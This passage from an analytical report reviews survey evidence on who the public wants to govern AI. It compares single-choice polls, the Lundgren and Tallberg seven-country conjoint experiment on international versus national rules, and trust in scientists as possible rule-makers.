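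The results for US leadership are harder to interpret. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. People who gave higher ratings were more likely to choose each option, even a foreign government, over "none of the above", which does not suggest support for American dominance. Sargent and colleagues conclude that these people were more likely to have a preference. Familiarity with AI may partly explain this, because RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications rated US leadership as more important, and the regression does not control for familiarity.

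Concern about China separates the national and multinational options more clearly. 72% rated their concern 6 or higher, the same share that gave such a rating to support for US leadership. People who were more concerned had higher odds of choosing the US government or private firms, but concern had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 1.2, so a five-point difference multiplied them by about 2.5.

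Sargent and colleagues also conclude that, even among people who see AI as a national competition, those who care more about monitoring are more favourable to multinational oversight. Their model cannot establish this, because it gives monitoring the same coefficient for everyone. Testing it would require an interaction term, which lets that coefficient differ between people who worry a lot about China and those who do not.

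People in households earning $50,000 or more a year also had over twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as those in households earning less than $25,000. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for people in Generation X or older as for Generation Z, and 1.4 times as high for men as for women. None of these relationships establishes what caused the choice. For example, someone may rate monitoring as important because they already like international institutions.

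### The problem of bundled options

RAND's multinational option was vague, but a survey option can also explicitly combine several things. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts in October 2023. They asked about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. When asked who should manage these risks, respondents had to choose just one of international, national or corporate governance.

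More than half of voters and more than half of experts chose the international option. Technology companies came far behind, with about 26% of voters and 15% of experts. If everyone picked one of the three options, less than a quarter of voters and at most about 35% of experts could have chosen national governance. The international option's lead among voters is much too large to be due to sampling error, although with only 400 voters, its share is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

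However, the international option covered treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). States usually create intergovernmental bodies by signing a treaty, so those two often go together. But NGOs, which include charities, campaign groups and many scientific societies, cannot impose legal duties on a state or a company. A voter who wanted an international society of scientists to write voluntary guidelines could reasonably have chosen the same option as a voter who wanted a binding treaty.

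Combining treaties, intergovernmental bodies and NGOs into one option could also have decided which option won. Suppose 54% of voters chose the international option, and a third of them favored each part. If the parts had been offered separately, each would have received 18%, and technology companies would have won with 26%. The real split could be quite different. The results show that most voters preferred some form of international governance to the alternatives, but not how many preferred a treaty.

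The survey's subject may also have increased support for the international option. No country could manage a risk to civilisation alone, so people who had such risks in mind had a reason to choose an international overseer over their own government.

### Computer science professors preferred a federal agency

A poll of experts that same year had nearly the opposite result. The news site Axios, the polling company Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 213 computer science professors at leading American universities in July and August 2023. According to Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*, 37% wanted a new federal "Department of AI" to regulate AI and 22% preferred a global organisation or treaty. Another 16% chose Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. About 14% thought that nobody could regulate AI and 3% that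 nobody should.

This poll split the national option among the new department, Congress and the White House. Together, the three drew 57%, against 22% for a global body. Congress alone, which passes the country's binding laws, had less support than the global body. If the poll had offered only Congress and a global body, either might have won, depending on which one supporters of the new department chose.

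Vote-splitting does not explain why these professors differed from the experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Combining the national answers widens the gap, since no more than about 35% of those experts can have chosen national governance. Part of the gap may exist because the experts' international option included NGOs. The two groups may also have had different problems in mind. In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), 42% of the professors were more worried about discrimination and bias from AI, which a national agency could plausibly handle. Unlike the experts' survey, the poll did not begin with a list of 18 large-scale risks.

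Axios cautions that the professors do not represent the general population. They belong to the profession that would write the rules under scientific self-regulation, but the poll did not offer self-regulation as an option.

### Split votes in surveys of the public

Newer polls have the same difficulty. In August 2026, Just Capital, an organisation that studies how companies can earn public trust, asked 1,000 US adults who should monitor AI safety (*Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 2026). A federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, came first with 23%. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI leaders, 13% chose an international board of industry experts, and 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. The remaining responses included 20% who were not sure.

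Those three industry options add up to 42%, almost twice the share of the leading federal agency. Calling this a win for industry would be just as misleading, because the 11% wanted Congress to supervise the industry. The 13% for an international board doesn't show how much support a treaty has either, since industry experts would sit on the board and its description includes no agreement between states.

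Listing parts of government as separate options can also obscure a majority for government oversight. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the technology industry as their preferred overseer of AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry narrowly came first, but 61% of voters chose some part of government.

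The autumn 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette did offer scientists as a choice, but it again split similar supporters between two options. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that national agencies finished very close behind international scientific organisations. About half of adults chose either international or independent scientific organisations. Adults who scored low on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can do put technology companies first, while high scorers put both kinds of scientific organisation ahead of all other options.

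### First choices and levels of support

Professors could pick only one option, so the 78% who did not choose a global organisation or treaty may include many who would have supported one alongside a federal agency.

Two Fox News polls suggest how much support a count of first choices can miss. Voters could choose only one body in December 2025, but in May 2026 Fox News (2026) asked how much responsibility each body should have, so voters could rate several highly. In May, 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, compared with the 28% who chose it in December. For state governments, the figures were 39% in May and 26% in December, and 51% in May wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility. Opinion may have changed between the polls, and the questions were worded differently, but the new format alone would have raised the figures.

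An option can also come first without much support. University of Toronto researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries in October and November 2023. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* reports that opinion on who should regulate AI was divided and that technology companies were the preferred choice. When asked directly, only 21% of people said they trusted these companies to regulate themselves.

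## Do people prefer international to national rules when two proposals compete?

People slightly prefer international AI rules to national ones, according to a seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. When one proposal was international and the other national, respondents chose the international one about 53% of the time. The preference was strongest for military AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

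The results of single-choice polls depended partly on how pollsters divided the options. This experiment avoided that problem because every proposal was either national or international, and each kind appeared equally often.

### How the experiment worked

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each country. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, including that people would prefer international rules.

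Each proposal had three features: its purpose, who would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. The introduction described national rules as "set nationally by each country", international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries", and regulation by technology firms as private self-regulation.

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). This is one of the pairs:

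| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 here might want safety, government control or national rules. The features varied at random across all 128,151 pairs, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

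### Purpose mattered most

Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents chose international proposals 2.92 percentage points more often than national ones. They plot the marginal means on a chart and give the exact differences in a table. Each feature had two equally common values, so its two marginal means must average 0.5. The marginal means are therefore about 0.515 for international proposals and 0.485 for national ones.

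| Feature | More popular value | Less popular value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety: 0.563 | Innovation: 0.437 | 12.5 points |
| Level | International: 0.515 | National: 0.485 | 2.9 points |
| Rule-maker | Government: 0.514 | Technology firms: 0.486 | 2.9 points |

The gap for purpose is about four times as large as either of the other two. All three gaps are much too large to be due to sampling error. The 95% range for the international lead is 2.1 to 3.8 points.

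The three features can be combined in eight ways. The next table shows how often Lundgren and Tallberg's model predicts people would choose each combination, and the average rating it predicts.

| Purpose | Rule-maker | Level | Chosen | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | International | 59% | 4.81 |
| Safety | Technology firms | International | 56% | 4.74 |
| Safety | Government | National | 56% | 4.75 |
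| Safety | Technology firms | National | 53% | 4.67 |
| Innovation | Government | International | 47% | 4.59 |
| Innovation | Technology firms | International | 44% | 4.52 |
| Innovation | Government | National | 44% | 4.53 |
| Innovation | Technology firms | National | 41% | 4.46 |

Every safety proposal did better than every innovation proposal. The model implies that, about 56% of the time, people would choose national safety rules written by technology firms over international innovation rules written by governments. On average, a proposal's purpose therefore affected choices more than its level and rule-maker combined.

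Even the least popular combination scored above 4, the rating for "neither support nor oppose", so people did not reject the options they liked less. International proposals averaged 4.66 and national ones 4.60. This fits the American approval surveys, where large majorities supported both forms and the differences between them were small.

### What does a three-point gap mean?

The 2.9-point gap understates the preference for international rules, because in many pairs both proposals were international or both were national. The survey never showed two identical proposals together, so each proposal could be paired with seven others. Three of those seven were at the same level, so about 43% of pairs offered no choice between international and national rules.

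When two international proposals compete, exactly half of them win. If *p* is the share who chose the international proposal when the levels differed, then

0.5146 = 3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.526. In other words, people chose the international proposal 52.6% of the time and the national one 47.4%, a gap of about 5 points. The same calculation gives 52.5% for government over technology firms and 60.9% for safety over innovation.

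A proposal's position on the screen affected choices more than whether it was international or national. Respondents chose the proposal on the left 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. This does not bias the comparison, because international proposals appeared equally often on each side, but it shows that many people's preference between international and national rules was weak enough for an irrelevant detail to outweigh it.

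Careless answers may also have made the preference look smaller than it was. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was random noise. Such noise pulls every marginal mean towards 0.5. If 40% of the answers in the seven-country experiment were effectively random, the other 60% would have favoured international proposals by 54.3% to 45.7%, which is still a modest lead.

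Lundgren and Tallberg included a demanding attention check, which only 61% of respondents passed. The preferences of those who passed were similar to everyone else's, though slightly stronger.

The preference for international rules was also 2.8 points stronger in the third set of pairs than in the first, which implies that it rose from roughly 2 points to 5. People may have warmed to international rules as they thought about more uses of AI, or they may have started paying attention to a feature they had ignored. The three areas appeared in random order, so this increase does not explain the differences between them.

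### Does the majority prefer international rules?

Even a clear lead for international proposals would not prove that most people prefer them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average effect of a feature can be the opposite of the majority's preference when a minority cares much more about the feature than the majority does.

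For example, suppose 24 out of 100 people always choose the international proposal. The other 76 mildly prefer national rules, but they act on that preference only when the two proposals are otherwise identical. If the proposals differ in purpose or in who makes the rules, they choose on that basis instead.

When the levels differ, the proposals are otherwise identical in one case out of four. The 76 people choose the national proposal in that case, and in the other three their choices split evenly between national and international. They therefore choose the international proposal 37.5% of the time (3/4 × 50%). Adding the 24 people who always choose it gives

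0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 37.5% = 52.5%

This is almost exactly the result of the experiment, even though three-quarters of these imaginary people prefer national rules.

The real population probably doesn't look like this. If it did, people sceptical of international cooperation should have clearly preferred national rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that they had almost no preference.

Researchers disagree about how much the risk of a misleading average matters. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the usual average effect is unsuited to describing preferences and proposes a different measure. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend the average as a meaningful summary of what people want. The average combines how many people hold a preference with how much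 weight they give it, so it is useful for predicting choices between complicated proposals but not for counting supporters.

### The preference was strongest for warfare

Respondents preferred international rules in all three areas, but the lead was small for the workplace and policing.

| Area | Safety | Government | International | Chose international when levels differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
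| Workplace | 0.561 | (0.503) | 0.511 | 51.9% |
| Policing | 0.559 | 0.523 | 0.508 | 51.4% |
| Warfare | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.525 | 54.4% |

The first three columns of figures are marginal means, and the figure in brackets is not statistically distinguishable from 0.5.

The questions about warfare accounted for more than half of the overall lead for international rules. Without them, the lead would have been about 1.9 points instead of 2.9. The overall result is therefore weaker evidence of support for international rules on civilian AI than it first appears.

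Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people want international rules for warfare because its effects cross borders most visibly. That is plausible, since a country that limits its own weapons gains little protection if its enemies don't limit theirs. Employers and police forces, by contrast, mostly affect people in their own country.

The wording of the texts may also have contributed. The text about warfare mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the texts about the workplace and policing mentioned no international issues. Respondents comparing proposals for military AI had therefore just read about international rules.

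### Five countries preferred international rules

The results varied more between countries than between uses of AI. In this table, figures in brackets are again not statistically distinguishable from 0.5.

| Country | Safety | Government | International | Chose international when levels differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.571 | (0.485) | 0.535 | 56.1% |
| India | (0.515) | (0.508) | 0.527 | 54.7% |
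| Brazil | 0.547 | 0.487 | 0.523 | 54.0% |
| Germany | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 53.6% |
| United Kingdom | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.517 | 52.9% |
| United States | 0.584 | 0.514 | (0.502) | 50.3% |
| China | (0.506) | 0.552 | 0.480 | 46.5% |

The order of the top five countries is uncertain. Even the difference between South Africa and the United Kingdom could be due to chance. The estimates for India, South Africa and the United Kingdom are less precise because people with little education rarely joined the online panels, so the answers of the few who did were given more weight. In India, one respondent could count as much as 17 average ones. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted people.

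The overall result also isn't an estimate of world opinion, because each country contributed about 2,000 people regardless of its size. If countries were weighted by population, China and India would dominate the result and largely cancel each other out, reducing the lead for international rules from 2.9 points to little more than 1 point.

Americans chose international proposals almost exactly half the time. Noise in the answers could hide a small preference, but the US result clearly differs from Germany's. In the 2023 YouGov poll, US voters preferred international to national regulation by 41% to 24%. Those voters had read arguments about the issue first, and opinion may have changed in the two and a half years between the surveys.

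Even for warfare, Americans had no significant preference between national and international rules. Four months earlier, 74% of US adults in the Program for Public Consultation survey had favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. These results are compatible, because someone can favour a treaty and be equally happy with national rules that do the same job. The treaty question was also about a ban on particular weapons, while the experiment did not specify what the rules would contain.

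Chinese respondents preferred national rules, most strongly for warfare. They also had the strongest preference for government over technology firms, at 10.5 points. Both results could reflect confidence in the Chinese state. Because China is an autocracy, some respondents may also have been reluctant to favour limiting their government's authority.

Only Brazil showed a statistically clear preference for rules developed by technology firms, by 2.6 points. South Africans leaned the same way by 3 points, but their smaller effective sample makes that result uncertain. In both countries, people showed this preference for rules on AI in the workplace but not in policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research suggesting that people turn to private organisations when their state is poorly equipped to manage a complex technology.

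### An earlier experiment found similar differences over safety

The preference for safety over innovation was about 22 points in the United Kingdom and 21 in Germany, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a similar division in a 2019 experiment, which suggests that it is not specific to one survey.

Ehret showed pairs of hypothetical algorithms to 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, and asked them which algorithm in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms differed in seven ways, including their effects on jobs, their use of personal data and whether they discriminated. Ehret did not vary who would impose the ban or whether it would be national or international, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether people prefer international to national rules.

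When an algorithm gathered data without consent, support for prohibiting it rose by 22 points in Germany and 14 in the United Kingdom, but by only 8 in India and 9 in China. Discrimination raised support for prohibition by 17 points in Germany and 10 in the United Kingdom, while the effects in India and China were too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of unemployment risk varied less between countries. A high risk raised support by 15 points in Germany, 11 in the United Kingdom and Chile, and 7 in China, and a somewhat high risk raised it by 7 points in India.

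Both experiments suggest that people in these countries differ in how much they want AI rules to prevent certain harms, although the country samples were small and the Indian one consisted mainly of urban, educated men. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, countries differed less about whether the rules should be international. The United Kingdom and China were 7 points apart on this, compared with 21 points on safety.

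### Internationalism predicts the preference, but ideology does not

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference either way.

The connection between people's answers to the sovereignty question and their choice between national and international AI rules makes sense, because the question is close to a general version of that choice. The connection mainly shows that people apply their broader views to AI, and it does not show where those views come from. Answering the sovereignty question first may also have strengthened the connection by reminding people of their opinions about international cooperation.

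People who saw AI as more of a risk had a much stronger preference for safety than others did, but differed less from them on whether rules should be national or international. Fear of AI therefore does not seem to lead directly to support for international rules. Worried people may want strict rules, whoever adopts them.

Left-right ideology made no meaningful difference. However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility for people's welfare. These questions cover economic views but not nationalism or attitudes to immigration, which may be more closely related to opinions about international rules.

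Elite status made little difference either. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for international rules was 1.5 points stronger, which could easily be due to chance. The groups differed much more on the other features. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

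### Does a country's position in AI explain its views?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries dominate AI. A leading country has more to lose from shared limits, while a country with a small AI industry can gain influence over technology that others build. Researchers have found similar patterns in opinion about trade and the environment.

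The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only two of the seven countries, China and the United States, are dominant AI powers, and they differ from the others in many ways besides AI. If leadership in AI were the main cause, Chinese and American respondents should have given similar answers, but they differed by 4.4 points, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

Results from the other countries are inconclusive. Lundgren and Tallberg chose their sample using an AI ranking that places India, Germany and the United Kingdom in the world's top ten, and only Brazil and South Africa outside it. Yet Indians preferred international rules at least as strongly as Brazilians did.

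Internationalism may explain some of the pattern. It was relatively high in Brazil and India, while Americans were more evenly divided. Americans may therefore be neutral about international AI rules because they are less keen on international cooperation generally, whatever their country's position in AI. Rivalry between countries could also matter. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that it affects which institutions people trust to govern AI.

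A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents that their country leads in AI and the other half that it is falling behind, using true statements about different measures of progress. If Lundgren and Tallberg are right, those told that their country leads should become less favourable to international rules.

### Are governments out of step with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the approaches of the major powers systematically differ from what citizens want. They describe the American approach as favouring innovation, self-regulation by companies and national rules, which was the least popular combination in the experiment. The European Union's approach is the closest to the most popular combination.

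American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation, by 17 points. But they preferred government to technology firms by less than 3 points, and had no clear preference for international over national rules. The model predicts that Americans would choose safety rules made by governments 60% of the time, whether national or international. A strict national law would therefore bring American policy as close to American opinion as a treaty would.

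The claim is weaker for China. Lundgren and Tallberg say that China's approach departs from citizens' preferences on whether rules should be national or international, but this is true only when respondents from all seven countries are counted together. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, in line with Chinese policy, and the combinations they chose most often were national rules made by the government.

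The average rating for every combination was above the midpoint, so even the less popular combinations were acceptable on average. The experiment shows which rules people prefer, but it doesn't show that they object to the current ones. The proposals also didn't mention any trade-offs. People might care less about safety if they knew what innovation they would give up, or less about international rules if they knew what their country would have to concede.

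### "International level" does not mean a treaty

Half of the experiment's international proposals were for self-regulation by technology firms. Unlike a treaty, an agreement between companies in many countries creates no legal duties for states.

The proposals closest to a treaty were international rules made by governments. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's preference for international rules did not differ significantly depending on whether governments or firms made them. Their estimates imply that international rules led national ones by about 3.3 points when governments made the rules and 2.6 points when firms did. The overall result is therefore a reasonable guide to how people compare rules agreed between governments with rules made by one government.

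Even those proposals did not say whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or which countries would take part. A respondent could have imagined a treaty with inspectors or a joint statement of principles. German respondents could also have been thinking of EU law. Researchers have run experiments on these details, including one by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, but it included only international proposals, so it can't show whether people would prefer a national one.

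Support for a rule could depend on whether it is binding. *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) reports a survey in which 1,025 Germans rated ways of making AI assistants more transparent and energy-efficient. Soft measures, such as labels, information and financial rewards, scored 3.9 out of 5 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, compared with 3.5 and 3.6 for hard measures, such as legal standards, bans and financial penalties.

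König and colleagues ran a rating survey, not a conjoint experiment, and did not vary whether the rules were national or international, or who made them. Their results still suggest that the preference for international rules may be hard to interpret. If some Germans chose international rules because they assumed these would be looser than national ones, a binding treaty could be less popular. It could also be more popular, because AI assistants are fairly harmless consumer products and people may want stricter rules for weapons or policing.

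To find out, an experiment would need to add legal force as a separate feature and include more kinds of rule-maker. Respondents in the seven-country experiment could choose between governments and technology firms, but none of the proposals came from scientists. Their slight preference for governments over firms does not show how either would compare with a scientific society.

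## Do people want scientists to set the rules themselves?

Americans trust scientists more than governments on AI, and in one survey about half wanted scientific organisations to decide whether and how advanced AI should be developed. There is much less evidence that people want scientists' rules to replace laws. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, and most of it measures trust in scientists rather than whether people want their advice or want them to replace lawmakers.

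### Do people trust scientists on AI?

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. It asked how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests and, separately, to manage its development and use. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen bodies for each task, so each figure below comes from about 630 to 830 people.

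The table shows the share with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, calculated from the full results in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. A dash means the survey did not ask about that body for that task.

| Body | Developing AI | Managing AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| Technology companies in general | 44% | 42% |
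| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil-society groups) | – | 39% |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations, such as AAAI | – | 38% |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
| International organisations, such as the UN and EU | – | 28% |
| US federal government ("civilian government" for developing) | 30% | 27% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

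The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a learned society that could write rules for its own profession, so the 38% is the figure closest to scientific self-regulation. Confidence in scientific organisations was 11 points higher than in the federal government and 9 points higher than in the United Nations. Both gaps are too large to be sampling error.

University researchers scored higher, at 50%, but only for developing AI. Universities are much better known than AAAI, which is a more likely reason for the difference than lower trust in scientists to manage AI. Confidence in technology companies and in organisations such as CERN was only slightly lower for managing AI than for developing it.

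Unfamiliarity also explains why technology companies appear slightly more trusted than scientific organisations. About 21% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about scientific organisations, compared with 13% for companies. Among people who gave an opinion, 48% had confidence in scientific organisations and 48% had confidence in companies.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) asked 2,700 US adults in early 2020 how much they trusted various groups to keep society's best interest in mind during the development of AI. About 23% mostly or very much trusted university scientists, compared with 18% for industry scientists, 14% for regulatory agencies that oversee AI and 9% for Congress. Including people who "somewhat trust" each group raises the figures to 62%, 58%, 53% and 35%. The order of the groups is a better guide than the percentages,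 which depend on whether "somewhat trust" counts as trust.

Experts were still trusted more than government six years later. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 poll in which 71% of Americans trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. At least 22% must therefore have trusted both independent experts and federal agencies. The four groups ranked in the same order in all three of Fathom's polls.

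The phrase "independent experts" could include auditors, lawyers or former regulators as well as scientists, and it seems to exclude the many AI researchers who work for AI companies. Fathom wants third-party experts to take part in AI oversight, which is less than putting them in charge of it.

High trust in "scientists" or "experts" may overstate trust in the people who would write AI's professional rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes research, published in June 2025, that asked US adults about scientists' credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. People saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. These views did not significantly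 improve between 2024 and 2025.

Machine-learning researchers trust scientific bodies more than the public does. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal).

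Researchers trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, giving both average scores above 2. They gave the EU 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The US public, surveyed in 2018, gave scientific associations about 1.4 and the United Nations 1.06. The researchers' trust in their own associations is unsurprising, but they evidently did not want to exclude international bodies. Only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, so the exact scores may not represent the whole profession.

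### Scientists as advisers

People also want scientists' advice. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the survey Bryson Gillette ran in autumn 2025, 69% included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, or international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. The question was about guidance, so these answers don't show that people want researchers to make the rules.

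Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how much of the future public debate about AI policy should focus on various areas. Respondents said 57% of the debate should focus on science and 42% on the public's values. This suggests that people see scientific evidence as central, although politicians could debate science without any scientists present. Respondents also left a large part of the debate for values, on which computer scientists have no special expertise.

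Scientists' role in policy divides the parties more than AI regulation does. Kennedy, Tyson and Funk (2022) reported a widening partisan divide over scientists' role in policy debates in *Americans Value U.S. Role as Scientific Leader*. In 2020, Calice and colleagues found that 79% of Democrats at least somewhat trusted university scientists on AI, compared with 48% of Republicans. Party gaps over national AI rules have been less than half as wide. Rules written by scientists could therefore start with less cross-party support than a national law, even though scientists are more trusted overall.

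### Company self-regulation is a separate question

Most questions about self-regulation concern companies. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its 2025 survey also refers to companies, describing adults as "preferring oversight akin to pharmaceuticals rather than industry 'self-regulation'".

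Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach Bryson Gillette tested, with 73% support, and 12% opposed strong regulation. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals had about the same support, and regulating it like software came third, ahead of the pause, which 64% supported. So at least a third of adults must have supported both the pharmaceutical and software models, although companies need official approval to sell a new medicine and usually need none to release software.

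Low support for rules set by companies could also mean low support for rules set by scientists, depending on why people object to the companies' rules. If people think a company will write weak rules to protect its profits, they might prefer rules from a scientific society, which sells no AI products. But if they object to any rules that lack legal force, they would object to a society's voluntary code too.

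Each explanation has some support. The profit motive would explain why people trust university scientists more than industry scientists, although in 2020 the gap was only about 5 points. In Fathom's poll, 87% considered accountability important even if it created liability risks for companies, which suggests that enforcement also matters. A scientific society can expel a member but can't make a company pay damages.

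Fathom also found that 61% of people trusted technology companies, but only 35% would leave decisions about AI to them, while 53% preferred shared decision-making. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% trusted companies but did not choose to leave the decisions to them. Many of the 71% who trusted independent experts could also be unwilling to leave the decisions to those experts.

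### Would people let scientists decide?

Bryson Gillette's question, on which about half of adults chose scientific organisations, came closest to asking directly whether people want scientists to set the rules for AI. Among the 61% of adults with moderate knowledge of what AI can do, international scientific organisations came first and national agencies second for expert-level AI, but the order was reversed for superhuman AI.

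The reversal may reflect a very small change in numbers, since international scientific organisations and national agencies had similar support overall. Still, people might reasonably want a body that can enforce its decisions when the danger is greater.

At least a fifth of the sample must have favoured both heavy regulation and scientific organisations as decision-makers, since 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. The survey did not ask whether scientists should have legal powers or whether Congress could overrule them. Support for scientists as decision-makers is therefore not the same as support for a voluntary code, the usual form of scientific self-regulation.

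Many people may not have a settled view on who should decide. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey that asked Americans who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Half said they did not know or refused to answer.

The clearest majority for letting scientists decide is on gene editing. STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016) reports a January 2016 telephone poll in which interviewers asked who should decide whether to allow changing the genes of unborn babies. Most respondents (53%) chose scientists, physicians and other technological experts, while 9% chose government officials and policymakers. Even among Democrats, only 16% chose the government.

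Respondents chose who should have the power to permit a technology, so the result measures more than trust. But the interviewers offered only experts and officials, and 31% of respondents volunteered another answer or rejected both. The interviewers did not offer the obvious compromise, in which experts judge whether a procedure is safe and elected representatives decide whether to legalise it.

Many respondents also had firm views about what the decision should be. In the same poll, 65% thought changing an unborn baby's genes to prevent serious disease should be illegal, and 83% thought the same about changing them to improve intelligence or physical characteristics. At least 18% must therefore have wanted experts to decide on editing to prevent disease while also wanting a law against it, which only a state can pass. For enhancement, the figure was at least 36%. Some of these people may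 have chosen experts because they expected experts to reject the editing.

Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013) reports a survey of 804 US adults about synthetic biology, the design of new or altered organisms. When asked about managing the benefits and risks of new science and technology, 69% had confidence in university scientists, 50% in businesses and 33% in the federal government. Although the government inspired the least confidence, 45% wanted it to regulate synthetic biology research, while 43% thought voluntary guidelines would be enough.

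Even among people with little confidence in the federal government, 38% wanted it to regulate the research. They made up roughly a quarter of all adults. However, the survey did not measure support for scientific self-regulation, because industry and government would have written the voluntary guidelines it asked about together.

Question wording may explain much of the difference between the 9% who chose government in the gene-editing poll and the 45% who chose it for synthetic biology. "Leave it up to government officials and policymakers" suggests politicians making a medical decision alone, while "regulated by the federal government" allows for an agency that employs scientists and follows their advice. The technologies also differ, and people may see gene editing as a matter for doctors. Advanced AI comes mostly from large companies, so the 53% who would leave gene editing to experts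 is weak evidence of what people want for AI.

### Expertise, speed and reach

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to notice new risks and find technical solutions because they work closely with the technology. They point to communities of experts who developed norms for nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments also adopted treaties on both, so these precedents support expert advice at least as much as self-regulation.

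The public accepts part of this argument. In the 2020 survey by Calice and colleagues, 55% agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge. But people do not want just any group with expertise to make the rules. Only 18% chose self-regulation in the 2023 YouGov poll where the reason given for it was that industry had more expertise.

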